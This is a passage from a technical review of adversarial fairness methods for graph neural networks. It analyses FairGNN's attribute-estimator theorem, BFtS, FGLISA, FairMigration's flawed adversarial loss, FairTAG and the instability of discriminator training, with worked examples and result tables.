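p(h | ŝ = 0) = b p₁(h) + (1 − b) p₀(h)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

p(h | ŝ = 1) − p(h | ŝ = 0) = (a − b) ( p₁(h) − p₀(h) )

At the game's minimum, the left side is zero for every h. Condition 2 ensures that a − b is nonzero, so p₁ = p₀, and a classifier that receives only h has a ΔSP of zero.

The theorem requires very little accuracy from the estimator. An estimator that is wrong 80 per cent of the time works as well as one that is right 80 per cent of the time, because swapping the groups' names makes no difference to the discriminator. But accuracy matters before training reaches the minimum because, by the same subtraction, the gap measured on the guesses is |a − b| times the true gap. With two equal groups and 20 per cent of guesses wrong in each, a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, so a measured gap of 3 points means a true gap of 5.

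The encoder's gain from removing the difference between groups shrinks even faster. In the earlier example, where a binary h equals 1 for 80 per cent of group 1 and 20 per cent of group 0, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.193. With these guesses, the shares become 68 and 32 per cent and the divergence falls to 0.066, so the encoder gains only about a third as much.

*Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (2022) describes the same proportionality for equalized odds and a counterintuitive consequence: for a fixed number of wrong guesses, the best estimator for measuring the gap divides its errors as unequally as possible between the groups. In the example, moving all the errors into group 1 raises a − b from 0.6 to 0.71. The guesses alone still aren't enough to compute the true gap, because a and b depend on the unknown attributes.

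### Whether the guess and the representation are independent

Dai and Wang defend condition 1 on the grounds that the estimator and the encoder share no parameters. But this does not make their outputs independent, because both networks use the same features and links and average over the same neighbours. For users who live in one region but have most of their friends in the other, the estimator will tend to guess the region wrongly, and the encoder will produce representations unlike those of others in their own region. Given s, wrong guesses are therefore associated with unusual values of h.

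A small example shows how much damage this can do. Let s be a fair coin, and let ŝ be wrong 20 per cent of the time, independently of s. Let h be 1 with probability 0.25 when s = 1 and the guess is right, always 1 when s = 1 and the guess is wrong, and always 0 when s = 0. For 1,000 people this gives:

| True s | Guess ŝ | People | Of these, h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 400 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
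| 0 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 400 | 0 |

Of the 500 people guessed to be in each group, 100 (20 per cent) have h = 1, so even the best discriminator does no better than chance and the adversarial game is at its minimum. But h is 1 for 40 per cent of the people actually in group 1 and for nobody actually in group 0, so a classifier that predicts the positive label when h = 1 has a ΔSP of 40 points. Condition 2 holds here (a = 0.8, b = 0.2), so the failure is entirely due to condition 1. FairGNN also penalises the covariance between the guessed group and the prediction, but this covariance is zero too.

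If group membership s helps to predict y, the encoder lowers its task loss by encoding s. The adversarial penalty applies only to the extent that the discriminator can match this information to the estimate ŝ, so it is smallest for people whose ŝ is wrong. Training may therefore push the encoder to encode s for these people in particular.

Soft guesses are a partial solution, which the theorem does not mention. The best discriminator for soft guesses outputs the average of ŝ among people with the same h. If ŝ were exactly the probability of s = 1 given everything the encoder reads, this average would equal P(s = 1 | h), and the discriminator would behave as if it had the true attributes, without any need for condition 1. But an estimator trained on 200 people will be far from exact. The example above depends on this kind of error, since the estimator puts half of the people with h = 1 in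 group 0 although all of them are in group 1.

Work outside graphs supports the same conclusion. In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) study corrections to a finished regression model when s is unavailable. They find that guessing s and then correcting by group generally fails to achieve parity, and in their illustration the original gap remains. The best fair prediction in their setting depends on the probability of s given the features, which a soft guess estimates. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) drops condition 1, which it lists as a common assumption in the literature, and instead bounds how far a gap measured on guesses can be from the true one.

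### FairGNN's tests of the estimator

Dai and Wang tested the estimator on Pokec-z, averaging five runs for each test. ΔSP was much larger when they removed the estimator and trained the discriminator only on the 200 users whose sensitive attributes were known. Replacing the GCN estimator with a perceptron that ignores the links lowered the AUC of the estimated attributes from 0.80 to 0.69 but made fairness only slightly worse. They then varied the number of known users from 200 to 3,000. With the estimator, ΔSP was very low at 200 and barely changed after that. Without it, the method needed far more known users to become effective, and its classification performance fell slightly as the number of known users grew.

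These experiments measure ΔSP on held-out users with their true regions, so they test the theorem's conclusion directly. Any dependence between the guesses and h on Pokec-z did little harm. However, the conditions were favourable. Linked users in this graph usually share a region, and an attribute that friends do not tend to share would be harder to guess. Dai and Wang also drew the 200 known users at random and assumed that their stated regions were true, though they acknowledge that social media users may enter a random gender to protect their privacy.

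### When people withhold the attribute selectively

Sensitive attributes are rarely missing at random. In a male-dominated profession, women may be less willing than men to state their gender, and missing answers in census and health surveys correlate with age, gender and race. The estimator learns mainly from people who disclose the attribute and makes more errors on those who do not. If disclosure also depends on y, so do the estimator's errors. Since h carries information about y, condition 1 fails again.

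*Fair Graph Machine Learning under Adversarial Missingness Processes* (Lina and Silva, 2023; ICLR 2026) studies the worst case of missing sensitive attributes. In its example, a model decides who gets credit, and the gender of several applicants is unknown. The gap in approval rates between genders is 25 points among applicants whose gender is known. Assigning each remaining applicant the majority gender of their neighbours reduces the gap to 9 points, which leaves a fairness algorithm little to correct, but another assignment raises it to 47.

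They then look for a pattern of missing attributes that misleads an estimator. They prove that finding the best such pattern is NP-hard, so they instead hide the attributes of the nodes with the fewest links, on which graph networks make the most errors. With fewer than half of the attributes known, a GCN estimator consistently underestimated the correlation between s and the label. Hiding attributes at random misled it less.

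Their method, BFtS ("Better Fair than Sorry"), makes the estimator a second opponent of the encoder. V is the discriminator's log-likelihood, computed on the guesses, and Lᵢ is the estimator's error on known attributes. With β for the encoder's weight and γ for the estimator's (they write α and β), the three players do the following:

- The encoder and classifier minimise Lₜ + βV.
- The discriminator maximises V.
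- The estimator minimises Lᵢ − γV.

The estimator is trained to make guesses that fit the known attributes and make the groups as easy as possible to tell apart. Each round updates the estimator, then the discriminator, then the encoder and classifier. For Lᵢ, Lina and Silva use a loss that requires a larger margin for the smaller group, because sensitive groups are often unequal in size.

Lina and Silva prove that the estimator finds the assignment of sensitive attributes with the largest ΔSP, and that the classifier minimises this worst case, which reaches zero at the optimum. The proof drops Lᵢ, the term that keeps the estimator's guesses plausible, and without it the result is too strong to be useful. If the estimator may assign any attribute to the people whose attributes are unknown, it can put everyone with a positive prediction in one group and everyone with a negative prediction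 in the other. Only a classifier that gives everyone the same prediction avoids this. In practice the method includes Lᵢ, so it defends against a pessimistic but plausible assignment, and the guarantee does not strictly apply. Lina and Silva acknowledge that BFtS may overestimate the bias and so lose accuracy, which they control through γ.

In their main comparison, 30 per cent of attributes were known. The gaps below are in percentage points, and the last two columns give the share of missing attributes that each method predicted correctly.

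| Graph | ΔSP, GCN | ΔSP, FairGNN | ΔSP, BFtS | ΔEO, FairGNN | ΔEO, BFtS | Correct, FairGNN | Correct, BFtS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 19.1 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 56% | 63% |
| Credit | 12.1 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 90% | 94% |
| German | 8.3 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 70% | 72% |
| NBA | 13.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 78% | 78% |
| Pokec-z | 12.1 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 81% | 83% |
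| Pokec-n | 11.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 84% | 87% |

BFtS had smaller fairness gaps than FairGNN on every graph, and its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was equal or up to 0.02 higher. Both methods scored a few hundredths lower on F1 than the plain GCN. FairGNN still reduced unfairness when sensitive attributes were selectively missing. On Bail, ΔSP fell by more than half even though FairGNN's estimator was right only 56 per cent of the time.

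Some of the differences are too small to be meaningful. Lina and Silva report a spread of about 0.04 for ΔSP on NBA over ten runs. But the smaller group in NBA has about 107 players, so changing one prediction in it moves ΔSP by almost a percentage point. The spreads are therefore probably in a different unit from the averages.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the worst-case idea. An estimator trained to make pessimistic guesses should be less accurate than one trained only to make correct guesses, but the BFtS estimator was at least as accurate on all six graphs. Lina and Silva credit the loss with the larger margin. When they replaced it with ordinary cross-entropy, ΔSP rose from 2.7 to 4.1 on German and from 1.1 to 2.1 on NBA. The cross-entropy version still beat FairGNN on German (4.1 against 5.7), but it was worse on NBA (2.1 against 1.2) and level on Credit (5.55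 against 5.60).

BFtS can also run with no known sensitive attributes. The estimator then trains on the task labels, on the assumption that the disadvantaged group is the one with the worse outcomes. On Pokec-z this gave a ΔSP of 5.1, about the same as FairGNN with 30 per cent of attributes known. But because the estimated attribute is now a stand-in for the label y, hiding it from the discriminator also removes information that the classifier needs. On Pokec-n, F1 fell to 0.70, against 0.73 with some attributes known.

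### Separating sensitive from other information

*Fair Graph Learning with Limited Sensitive Attribute Information* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) also criticises FairGNN for assuming that the known attributes are an unbiased sample. Its method, FGLISA, instead relies on a causal model in which s influences some of a person's features and links, nothing influences s, and s has no direct effect on y. Being male, for example, affects height in the same way whether or not a man discloses his gender. A pattern learned from the few people whose s is known should therefore hold for the others.

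FGLISA learns two hidden vectors for each node, one for the information that s influences and one for the rest, by training a network to reconstruct the features, links, labels and known attributes from them. Two small adversarial networks are trained to detect dependence between the vectors, and the main network is trained to remove it. FGLISA then estimates s from the first vector only, so that unrelated information (such as race, when s is gender) does not distort the estimate. It uses a separate penalty, rather than a discriminator on h, to reduce the statistical dependence between the predictions and the estimated groups.

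Wang and colleagues noticed that joint training lets a model lower its fairness penalty by changing the guesses, for instance by relabeling a man with a positive prediction as a woman. FairGNN's objective has the same problem. They prevent this by training the guesses first and then blocking the fairness penalty's gradient from reaching them. This keeps the guesses fixed, but the model can still adjust its predictions to exploit errors in them, as in the 1,000-person example, where the guesses were also fixed.

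| Graph | Accuracy, GCN | Accuracy, FairGNN | Accuracy, FGLISA | ΔSP, GCN | ΔSP, FairGNN | ΔSP, FGLISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 78.1 | 68.7 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 12.3 | 5.8 |
| Pokec-z | 69.9 | 68.9 | 69.5 | 7.5 | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| Pokec-n | 68.9 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 8.4 | 3.6 | 1.6 |

FGLISA had the smallest gaps on all three graphs but was 5.3 points less accurate than FairGNN on Pokec-n. On Credit, Wang and colleagues found that FairGNN was more than nine points less accurate than the plain GCN and had a slightly larger ΔSP, whereas Lina and Silva found that it more than halved the gap. Wang and colleagues' main text does not give the share of attributes that were known, so it is unclear whether scarcer attributes or different tuning explains the difference.

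The causal assumption that nothing influences s suits some attributes better than others. Nothing in a person's record causes their age, but people move to another region for school or work, so the assumption is doubtful on the Pokec graphs, where s is region.

### Privacy and methods that do not guess

An estimator that uses only 200 disclosures to guess the region of more than 67,000 other people reveals information that many of them chose not to share. More accurate guesses make the discriminator more useful but also worsen this privacy problem. *FairGE* objects to FairGNN on privacy grounds, and Luo and colleagues raise the same concern about fairness methods in general, though their own system contains an estimator.

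Zhu and colleagues avoid guessing sensitive attributes because they consider wrong guesses a common reason that fairness constraints fail or backfire. Their method, Grad2Fair, has no discriminator and instead uses the gradient of the task loss with respect to each misclassified node's features. Across seven synthetic graphs, the difference between the two groups' average gradients correlated with ΔSP at 0.93. On Pokec-z, however, the gradients of the two regions overlapped completely. Grad2Fair therefore first exaggerates a model's bias by training it only on the nodes it classifies most confidently. It then trains a second model, giving more weight to the nodes that the first misclassified with large gradients. Because the method never receives s, the user cannot choose which attribute it protects.

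## Fine-tuning a pre-trained encoder under the discriminator's constraint

FairGNN trains its encoder on task labels from the first step, so it has no pre-trained encoder to damage. Fine-tuning starts from an encoder that has already learned without labels, and it can damage that encoder in two ways. The label loss can bring back differences between groups that pre-training had reduced, and the discriminator can push the encoder to discard features that the classifier needs. Raising β counters the first problem but worsens the second, so anyone tuning β needs to know which of the two is happening.

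### How the label loss brings group differences back

Suppose pre-training has produced a perfectly invariant encoder, so h has the same distribution in both groups. In the earlier example of twenty card holders, the base rates of repayment were 0.8 for customers over 25 and 0.5 for younger ones. Let h be a single number and the classifier C(h) = σ(wh + c), with w positive. After fitting, the classifier gives both groups the same average probability of repaying, 0.65, because h does not distinguish them.

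The gradient of one person's cross-entropy loss with respect to h is (C(h) − y)w. The average of C(h) − y is 0.65 − 0.8 = −0.15 among older customers and 0.65 − 0.5 = +0.15 among younger customers. Gradient descent therefore pushes the two groups' representations in opposite directions, in proportion to the difference in base rates.

All nodes share the encoder's weights, so the encoder can't move each person separately. It separates the groups by putting more weight on input columns that differ between them. Take one such column, a, already averaged over neighbours. Its mean is +m among the older customers and −m among the younger ones, and within each group it has no relation to repayment. Suppose that pre-training left the encoder's weight on this column, θ, at zero. The average gradient is then

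∂Lₜ/∂θ = ½(−0.15)(m)w + ½(0.15)(−m)w = −0.15mw

so the first step on the labels raises θ above zero, and h begins to reveal age. The column is useful to the classifier only as a stand-in for age, which predicts repayment in this data.

The discriminator does not prevent this first step, because its penalty has zero slope at full invariance. Let D(h) = σ(uh + e), where u = 0 as long as h is invariant. The discriminator begins to oppose the label loss only after θ has moved and it has learned the new difference. With s = 1 for the younger customers, u becomes negative, and while θ is small the adversarial part of the encoder's gradient is

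−β ∂Lₐ/∂θ = β|u|m/2

The two gradients cancel when β|u| = 0.3w, where u is the discriminator's weight, w is the classifier's weight, and 0.3 is the difference in base rates. The groups keep moving apart until |u| reaches 0.3w at β = 1, or 3w at β = 0.1.

### How the discriminator removes useful features

Suppose column a instead counts the months in which a customer paid on time. Older customers still score higher on average, but the column also separates people who repay from people who default within each age group. The discriminator's gradient does not change, because it depends on s and D(h), not y. It therefore lowers θ just as strongly when the column is good evidence about repayment as when it is only a proxy for age.

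A large β pushes θ towards zero for everybody. The encoder then gives the same representation to a 30-year-old who pays on time and a 30-year-old who always pays late, although the difference between them has nothing to do with age. The distributions can be made equal without losing this information. If other columns reveal age, the encoder could use them to estimate the age difference in a, subtract it, and keep the variation within each group. Gradient descent may not find that solution, and shrinking θ is often easier.

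Pre-trained features are especially likely to be lost during fine-tuning because the pre-training losses usually stop when it starts. After that, neither Lₜ nor Lₐ rewards the encoder for keeping information that does not help predict the available labels.

To separate the two kinds of damage, a researcher could train probes for s and y on frozen copies of the encoder from before and after fine-tuning. If the probes predict s better from the later copy, the encoder has lost fairness, and if they predict y worse, it has lost usefulness. ΔSP alone can't show this, because it also depends on the classifier.

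### FairMigration's label-free stage

Hu and colleagues built their method, FairMigration, around the first kind of damage. Its label-free stage uses the two copies of the graph described earlier. Write h⁰(v) and h¹(v) for a person's representations from the copies with every sensitive attribute set to 0 and to 1. The contrastive loss for person v, with another person r drawn at random, is

1 − cos(h⁰(v), h¹(v)) + cos(h⁰(v), h¹(r))

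The first part rewards the encoder for ignoring the sensitive column. The last term penalises an encoder that gives everybody the same vector.

A decoder also reconstructs each person's features from h. For the sensitive column, the loss on the reconstructed value r is (r − 0)² + (r − 1)², which is smallest at r = ½. This removes the incentive to store s in h but does not penalise storing it, since the decoder can output ½ and ignore h. The decoder must still reconstruct the other columns, so training still encourages the encoder to keep any that correlate with s. Both copies of the graph also contain the same proxies and links. The stage therefore makes the encoder insensitive to the sensitive column, which is weaker than marginal invariance.

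The distinctive part of the method is that it changes who belongs to which group. Each node starts in its true group, and during pre-training FairMigration repeats the following steps:

1. Add up the representations of each group's members to obtain a prototype for the group.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every node and the prototype of its own group.
3. Find the mean and standard deviation of these similarities within each group, and move any node that lies more than two standard deviations below its group's mean to the other group.
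4. Add a migration loss, the average of 1 − cos(h, other group's prototype) over the nodes that moved, which pulls them towards their new group.

For example, if the mean similarity is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.10, every node below 0.60 changes group. If the similarities follow a normal distribution, about 2.3 per cent of the nodes fall below the threshold in one pass. For any distribution, the share can't exceed one fifth, by the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. A node below the threshold changes group even if it is no closer to the other prototype. With two groups, Hu and colleagues flip the node's value.

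The full objective is L_mig + γ(αL_con + (1 − α)L_rec), where L_mig is the migration loss, L_con the contrastive loss and L_rec the reconstruction loss. Each node's terms are multiplied by the size of the larger group divided by the size of the node's own group, so that the smaller group counts as much as the larger one.

Hu and colleagues expect the reassigned groups to correspond to the true labels instead of s. This stage never uses the labels, so nothing in it steers the groups towards them, and Hu and colleagues do not measure how closely the final groups match the labels in their experiments.

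### FairMigration's supervised stage

When the first stage ends, FairMigration fixes the reassigned groups and starts training on labels. It adds a small neural network as the classifier and trains it together with the encoder on

Lₜ + λL_mig − βL_A

where L_A is the discriminator's loss. Hu and colleagues say that they add the last two terms to "avoid the encoder being undermined by the fairness reduction in supervised learning". An alternative is to freeze the encoder and train only an adapter behind it, as in *Endowing Pre-trained Graph Models with Provable Fairness* (2024).

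This objective omits the contrastive and reconstruction losses, so nothing directly keeps the encoder insensitive to the sensitive column during fine-tuning, and any protection depends on the two added terms. The migration loss acts only on nodes that are unusual for their group, pulling them towards the other group's prototype. If the fixed groups still largely follow s, this mixes the two original groups. If they now follow y instead, as Hu and colleagues hope, the loss does little to limit the encoder's dependence on s.

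The search covered λ from 5 to 20 and β from 0.01 to 1. With a GCN, the fairest results came at λ = 20 and β = 1 on Credit and Income, and at λ = 5 and β = 0.1 on Bail. Raising β on Bail made the predictions slightly less fair.

### The printed adversarial loss cancels its own discriminator

The supervised stage uses two networks to predict s. An estimator takes the features and links and outputs ŝ, and the discriminator outputs D(h). Hu and colleagues include the estimator because some people may give a false attribute, although every attribute is known in their experiments.

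They also change the usual loss. As shown earlier, ordinary cross-entropy can reward the encoder for swapping the two groups' representations, which still reveals who belongs to which group. To prevent this, they add a second pair of terms with the groups reversed. In the notation used here, with N nodes, the loss is

L_A = −(1/2N) Σ [ D log ŝ + (1 − D) log(1 − ŝ) + (1 − D) log ŝ + D log(1 − ŝ) ]

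This is equation 23 in the revision of March 2024 and equation 20 in the first preprint. The factor on log ŝ is D + (1 − D) = 1, and the factor on log(1 − ŝ) is (1 − D) + D = 1, which leaves

L_A = −(1/2N) Σ [ log ŝ + log(1 − ŝ) ]

The discriminator's output, D(h), no longer appears in the formula. With ŝ = 0.8, a node contributes 0.916 to the average whether D(h) is 0.9 or 0.1. The average therefore gives no gradient to the discriminator. It gives none to the encoder either, because ŝ comes from a separate network that takes the graph directly as input. Fine-tuning with this formula is equivalent to training on Lₜ + λL_mig alone.

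Exchanging D and ŝ does not repair the formula, which becomes −½[log D + log(1 − D)] for each node. This is smallest at D = ½ and does not involve s, so a discriminator that minimises it learns to output ½ for every node. The formula could serve as the encoder's loss if an ordinary cross-entropy loss trained the discriminator separately on the true s. It equals 0.693 at D = 0.5 and 1.204 at both 0.1 and 0.9, so swapping the groups would not lower the encoder's loss, as Hu and colleagues wanted. However, the encoder would have to minimise the formula, so it would need a plus sign in the objective, where they print −β.

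In another apparent slip, the first preprint uses D(h) as the target in the estimator's own loss, so none of the adversarial equations trains a network on the true s.

Neither preprint links to code, so the results are the main evidence of what Hu and colleagues ran. They suggest that the code contained a working adversarial term. If the term had no gradient, runs with and without it would differ only in their random seeds. But with a GCN, ΔSP on Credit over ten runs was 9.35 ± 2.30 without the discriminator and 6.13 ± 2.09 with it. If the ± figures are standard deviations, this difference is about three standard errors, and the differences on Bail and Income are about four and five. Choosing the best hyperparameters for the full method could explain part of the advantage, but probably not all of it.

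### What the discriminator contributed

Hu and colleagues tested every variant on three encoders: a GCN, a jumping knowledge network (JK), which combines the outputs of all layers at the end, and APPNP, which spreads information over longer distances with a version of PageRank. The figures are ΔSP in percentage points, averaged over ten runs. The third column shows the variant without reassigned groups, in which the discriminator appears to be the only fairness term during fine-tuning.

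| Encoder and graph | Plain encoder | No reassigned groups | No discriminator | Full FairMigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Credit | 13.40 | 10.79 | 9.35 | 6.13 |
| GCN, Bail | 7.44 | 6.30 | 6.26 | 5.80 |
| GCN, Income | 25.98 | 27.06 | 19.00 | 14.15 |
| JK, Credit | 12.10 | 11.00 | 11.15 | 8.76 |
| JK, Bail | 7.85 | 8.67 | 7.73 | 7.09 |
| JK, Income | 29.73 | 28.99 | 24.54 | 25.32 |
| APPNP, Credit | 13.51 | 11.61 | 8.44 | 8.02 |
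| APPNP, Bail | 5.25 | 1.82 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| APPNP, Income | 24.85 | 28.63 | 21.24 | 21.99 |

The full method had a smaller gap than the plain encoder in all nine settings, and a smaller gap than Hu and colleagues' re-run of FairGNN in eight. Adding the discriminator had a less consistent effect. It reduced ΔSP in all three GCN settings but increased it on Income with JK, and on Bail and Income with APPNP. Hu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is "an unstable strategy", meaning that its effect changes from one setting to another, not that the losses oscillate within a run.

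The three increases are too small to count as harm. On Income with JK, for example, the value rose from 24.54 ± 3.91 to 25.32 ± 3.14, about half a standard error. The improvement on Credit with APPNP, from 8.44 ± 4.43 to 8.02 ± 1.75, is no more convincing. The discriminator clearly helped on the three GCN settings and on Credit with JK, and elsewhere its effect can't be distinguished from zero. It may have made training less reliable on Income with APPNP, where the spread between runs doubled from 3.53 to 7.19 points, but the spread for the same encoder fell on Credit.

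The variant without reassigned groups comes closest to testing the discriminator as the only constraint on fine-tuning. It did worst on Income, where its ΔSP was between 27 and 29 points for all three encoders, about the same as or worse than that of the plain encoders. The gradient calculation implies this pattern for a graph with a large difference in base rates, because the label loss then pushes the groups apart harder. Income may have such a difference, since the plain encoders' gaps were much larger there than on the other two graphs. Removing the reassigned groups raised ΔSP more than removing the discriminator did in all the GCN settings, though the two were almost equal on Bail.

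There is little sign that the discriminator removed useful features at these settings, except perhaps on Income with the GCN. Adding it changed task AUC by less than 0.4 points in seven of the nine settings. In the other two, AUC fell by 0.86 on Income with the GCN and rose by 2.17 on Credit with APPNP. On Income, the complete method's AUC was lower than the plain encoder's by about two points with the GCN and JK and by five with APPNP (84.09 to 79.04). The version without the discriminator lost nearly as much with JK and APPNP, but only about half as much with the GCN.

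Hu and colleagues did not train a probe before and after fine-tuning, so their central premise, that supervised learning would undermine the pre-trained encoder, remains untested. They plotted how similar each group's members are to their own prototype during supervised training, and the gap between the two groups' curves shrinks. This similarity measures how tightly each group clusters, but not where the clusters are. If the two groups clustered tightly around opposite points, both similarities would be almost 1 and the curves would nearly coincide, yet a probe could identify every person's group.

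### Language models fine-tuned on links

When each node in a graph comes with text, such as a user's profile, a language model can serve as the first encoder. Researchers fine-tune it to predict which nodes are linked, then pass its output to a graph network. Luo, Gu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fair Text-Attributed Graph Representation Learning* that this fine-tuning degrades fairness. Most links join members of the same group, so the model can reach a low training loss by learning that pattern, even if it predicts links between groups badly.

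Their direct evidence is the average squared distance between the representations of two nodes in the same group. On Pokec-n it was 44.4 for simple word-based vectors, 20.1 for a language model not trained on the graph, and 15.1 for SimTEG, which fine-tunes the language model on links. On Cora, a network of papers that cite one another, the distances were 26.3, 20.9 and 12.5. Compared with the untuned model, fine-tuning shrank the distance by a quarter on Pokec-n and by 40 per cent on Cora. They also prove that if encoding shrinks these distances by δ, a graph network with K layers widens the gap in link predictions by at least a multiple of δ that grows with K.

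The distances alone do not show that the groups have moved apart. A model that shrank all its vectors by the same factor would reduce distances within groups and between groups alike. The link predictions give a better test. Luo and colleagues report, among other measures, the difference between the rate of predicted links for pairs within a group and that for pairs from different groups. Here is that gap, in points, with a GCN on top of the language model, together with the AUC for link prediction:

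| Graph | Gap, language model without fine-tuning | Gap, SimTEG | Gap, FairTAG | AUC, SimTEG | AUC, FairTAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 53.4 | 52.2 | 43.6 | 92.4 | 93.9 |
| CiteSeer | 57.7 | 57.5 | 42.7 | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| PubMed | 40.1 | 39.8 | 29.1 | 95.2 | 96.0 |
| Pokec-n | 60.9 | 62.1 | 47.5 | 83.9 | 84.9 |

Fine-tuning with SimTEG widened the gap only on Pokec-n, by 1.2 points, which is less than the spread between runs. With a graph attention network on top, it narrowed the gap on all four graphs by two to six points. The results do not support the claim that fine-tuning on links generally makes language-model encoders less fair. They do show that a large gap remains after ordinary fine-tuning, and that a training method designed to reduce the gap can do so.

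That method, FairTAG, contains no discriminator. It first fine-tunes one language model on all the links, then scores every training example by the model's error Q, scaled between 0 and 1. A second model trains on each example with probability Q + γ(1 − Q). With γ = 0.2, an example with an error of 0.05 has a 24 per cent chance of selection, and one with an error of 0.9 has a 92 per cent chance. For the examples left out, the second model learns to reproduce the first model's predictions, so that it does not forget the easy cases. The selection never uses the sensitive attribute, so it works to the extent that the easy examples follow the pattern of links within groups.

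The last step does use the attribute. It selects anchor nodes, which have links to both groups, and trains the model to assign a higher probability to their links with the other group. Luo and colleagues adapted this from preference optimisation, which trains chatbots to favour one answer over another. They avoid lowering the probability of links within a group, because those predictions are often correct.

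FairTAG addresses the loss of fairness in the examples that cause it, which produce the label gradient, while a discriminator has to counter that gradient afterward. Its tests cover link prediction, but nobody has yet shown that it works for node classification, where the group difference can come from the labels themselves.

### How much pre-training there is to lose

The seriousness of the second kind of damage, the loss of usefulness, depends on how much pre-training contributed in the first place. Copetti, De Grandis and Santambrogio (2026), in *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?*, tested eight pre-training objectives on three kinds of encoder. They froze each encoder, trained a linear classifier on its output, and compared the result with two simpler alternatives. One was the same encoder with its initial random weights. The other had no trained encoder at all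 and averaged the raw features over neighbours twice. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for a GCN:

| Graph | Averaged features, no encoder | Untrained GCN | Pre-trained GCN (mean of eight objectives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.0 | 73.2 | 80.1 |
| CiteSeer | 72.3 | 59.1 | 66.8 |
| PubMed | 79.7 | 73.9 | 79.5 |
| Amazon Computers | 89.5 | 87.2 | 88.5 |
| Amazon Photo | 92.8 | 91.9 | 92.2 |
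| Coauthor CS | 93.1 | 91.1 | 92.4 |

Pre-training improved on random weights by five to eight points on the three citation graphs, which have only 20 labelled nodes per class, and by about a point or less on the three others. On average it did not beat plain averaging on any of the six graphs, though some individual methods did. When Copetti and colleagues tuned every objective and chose one by its validation score, the chosen objective beat plain averaging by about 1.7 points on both Cora and PubMed. Very scarce labels also favoured pre-training on some graphs, by 8.7 points on Cora with one label per class. The fairness benchmarks usually have far more labels per class than that. For instance, Dai and Wang use 500 labelled users in two classes on Pokec-z.

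Copetti and colleagues did not fine-tune their encoders or measure fairness, and FairMigration's objective is not among the eight objectives. But Hu and colleagues' ablation gave a similar result for accuracy. Removing the self-supervised stage and keeping the rest of FairMigration changed AUC by about a point or less on Credit and Bail with every encoder. On Income, AUC was 0.6 to 2.2 points higher without the stage. The stage did improve fairness. With a GCN, it lowered ΔSP from 10.69 to 6.13 on Credit and from 21.11 to 14.15 on Income. On these graphs, pre-training adds little accuracy that fine-tuning could destroy, so it is more important to preserve the fairness gained in the first stage.

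The study also suggests that differences in output scale could distort the missing comparison of an encoder before and after fine-tuning. On Coauthor CS, the measured benefit of pre-training was 9.5 points with a linear classifier trained for only 100 steps, but 1.5 points with a regularised classifier trained on the same representations. Most of the difference arose because the untrained encoder's output was about 25 times smaller in scale than that of the pre-trained encoders, so the short training run could not fit it well. When Copetti and colleagues equalised the scales by multiplying each representation by a single number, which left its information unchanged, the short run's estimate fell from 9.60 to 1.24 points.

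The same artefact could affect a probe for s, because fine-tuning changes the scale of h. A briefly trained probe could show a change in leakage when only the scale had changed. Standardising each coordinate of h before training the probe mostly removes this problem. In the same experiment, a probe with standardised inputs gave 2.26 points at both scales.

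## Instability in training and the methods used against it

Hu and colleagues called adversarial training unstable because its effect varied between graphs and encoders. A single training run can also be unstable. Each update to the encoder or discriminator is based on the other network's current weights, but those weights then change, so training may not end with an encoder that represents both groups alike.

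### A game that circles its own solution

A very small version of the game shows the problem. Let everybody in group 1 have the representation h = θ and everybody in group 0 have h = −θ, so that the groups coincide only at θ = 0. The discriminator is D(h) = σ(uh), and there is no task loss. Write q = σ(−uθ) for the probability that the discriminator gives to the wrong group, which is the same for everybody. If both networks update at once, a step of size μ is

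u ← u + μqθ

θ ← θ − μβqu

If training starts at θ = 1 and u = 0, with β = 1, the discriminator learns to associate a high h with group 1, so u rises and the encoder lowers θ. When θ reaches zero the groups coincide, but u is now about 1, so the encoder's next step takes θ below zero. This reverses the groups' positions, and the discriminator misclassifies everyone until u also falls below zero. The encoder then starts raising θ again.

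With very small steps, θ² + βu² stays constant, so the weights θ and u move around an ellipse indefinitely and the groups coincide only twice per lap. With a finite step size μ, each update multiplies θ² + βu² by 1 + βμ²q², so the ellipse grows. Near the centre, q is about one half, so with β = 1 and μ = 0.1, θ² + βu² grows about twelvefold in 1,000 steps.

Groups in real data overlap, which pulls u back towards its best value and damps the swings. Weight decay also damps them. Whether the damping is strong enough to stop the swings depends on β, the learning rates and the data. If it is not, the measured ΔSP depends on the epoch at which training stops.

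### Weak, strong and confidently wrong discriminators

The encoder receives information about s only through the discriminator's gradient, which for one node is (D(h) − s)u. If the discriminator is weak, u is close to zero or points in an arbitrary direction, so the gradient is useless. If it is strong, u is large, and the gradient depends on whether the discriminator classifies the node correctly. The third column below gives the factor that multiplies u, with positive values pushing the encoder to make the discriminator less certain of the true group. The last column gives the same factor for FairVGNN's encoder loss, (D − 0.5)².

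| Probability given to the true group | Discriminator's cross-entropy | Push when the encoder maximises cross-entropy | Push when the encoder minimises (D − 0.5)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.100 | 0.072 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.900 | −0.072 |
| 0.001 | 6.908 | 0.999 | −0.001 |

The encoder gets almost no gradient when the discriminator is correct and almost certain, even though this is when the group is easiest to predict from h. Once h moves to the wrong side of the discriminator's boundary, the gradient jumps to nearly the full size of u, which is large. A strong discriminator can therefore stall the encoder and then cause a large update.

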